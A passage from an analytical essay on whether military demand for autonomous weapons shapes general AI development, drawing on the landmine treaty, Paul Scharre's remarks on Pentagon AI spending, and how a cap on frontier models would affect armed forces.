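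The treaty still binds 162 countries, and three joined during the same reporting period. The five that left were only about 3 per cent of the members, but they all border or lie near a state that uses mines heavily. For them, p is close to 1, and a rule that depends on mutual restraint offers little. A treaty against autonomous weapons would face the same problem with the same neighbour. Still, the landmine ban kept tens of millions of mines out of use for a generation, so a limit can do much good even if some members abandon it under threat.

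### Whether military demand spreads to general AI

Narrow weapons would matter less to Aguirre's kind of limit if they stayed narrow. But military demand might draw the whole AI industry towards autonomous general systems, through the companies, models or money that military and civilian AI share. The public evidence for this is fairly weak, and much of it suggests that technology is moving from civilian to military use.

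In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Scharre said that defence research once supplied technology to civilian industry, but armed forces now get AI from companies. The Pentagon paid for 36 per cent of the world's research and development in 1960 and pays for about 3 per cent today. It could once change what engineers everywhere worked on by deciding that rockets were important, but it cannot do the same with AI.

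The best-known suppliers of drone autonomy, such as The Fourth Law and Swarmer, don't make the leading general models. They use civilian parts, including Nvidia's small computers and open-source recognition software. General models have also moved from civilian use into Maven and espionage. No general agent is known to have grown out of a drone's guidance software.

Military spending on AI is also small by the AI industry's standards. Scharre put AI at about 1 per cent of American military spending, which he called "not even a priority", so he rejects the term "arms race". The 2027 drone request would raise that share if Congress granted it, but only $4.5 billion of it is for software that coordinates autonomous systems. By comparison, Aguirre puts yearly investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars.

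Governments may have more influence through the rules they reject than over how companies build AI agents. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and the European exemption both protect a state's freedom to use general AI however it chooses. A government that relies on such agents for hacking and intelligence has a reason to oppose a cap on them. But neither the demand nor the exemption is direct evidence that armed forces have blocked a limit on civilian development.

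Scharre's view of military adoption suggests that a cap on stronger models might hinder armed forces less than they fear. He told Rodriguez that the American military was at best five years behind the AI frontier, and perhaps ten, so a lead of six to twelve months for one country's laboratories meant very little. If so, armed forces could spend years learning to use existing models before a cap held them back. His estimate seems too long for general models, since the Pentagon had Claude on classified systems within a few years of ChatGPT's release, but it is more convincing for weapons. Cyber units would notice a cap first, because they can install a new model without building any hardware.
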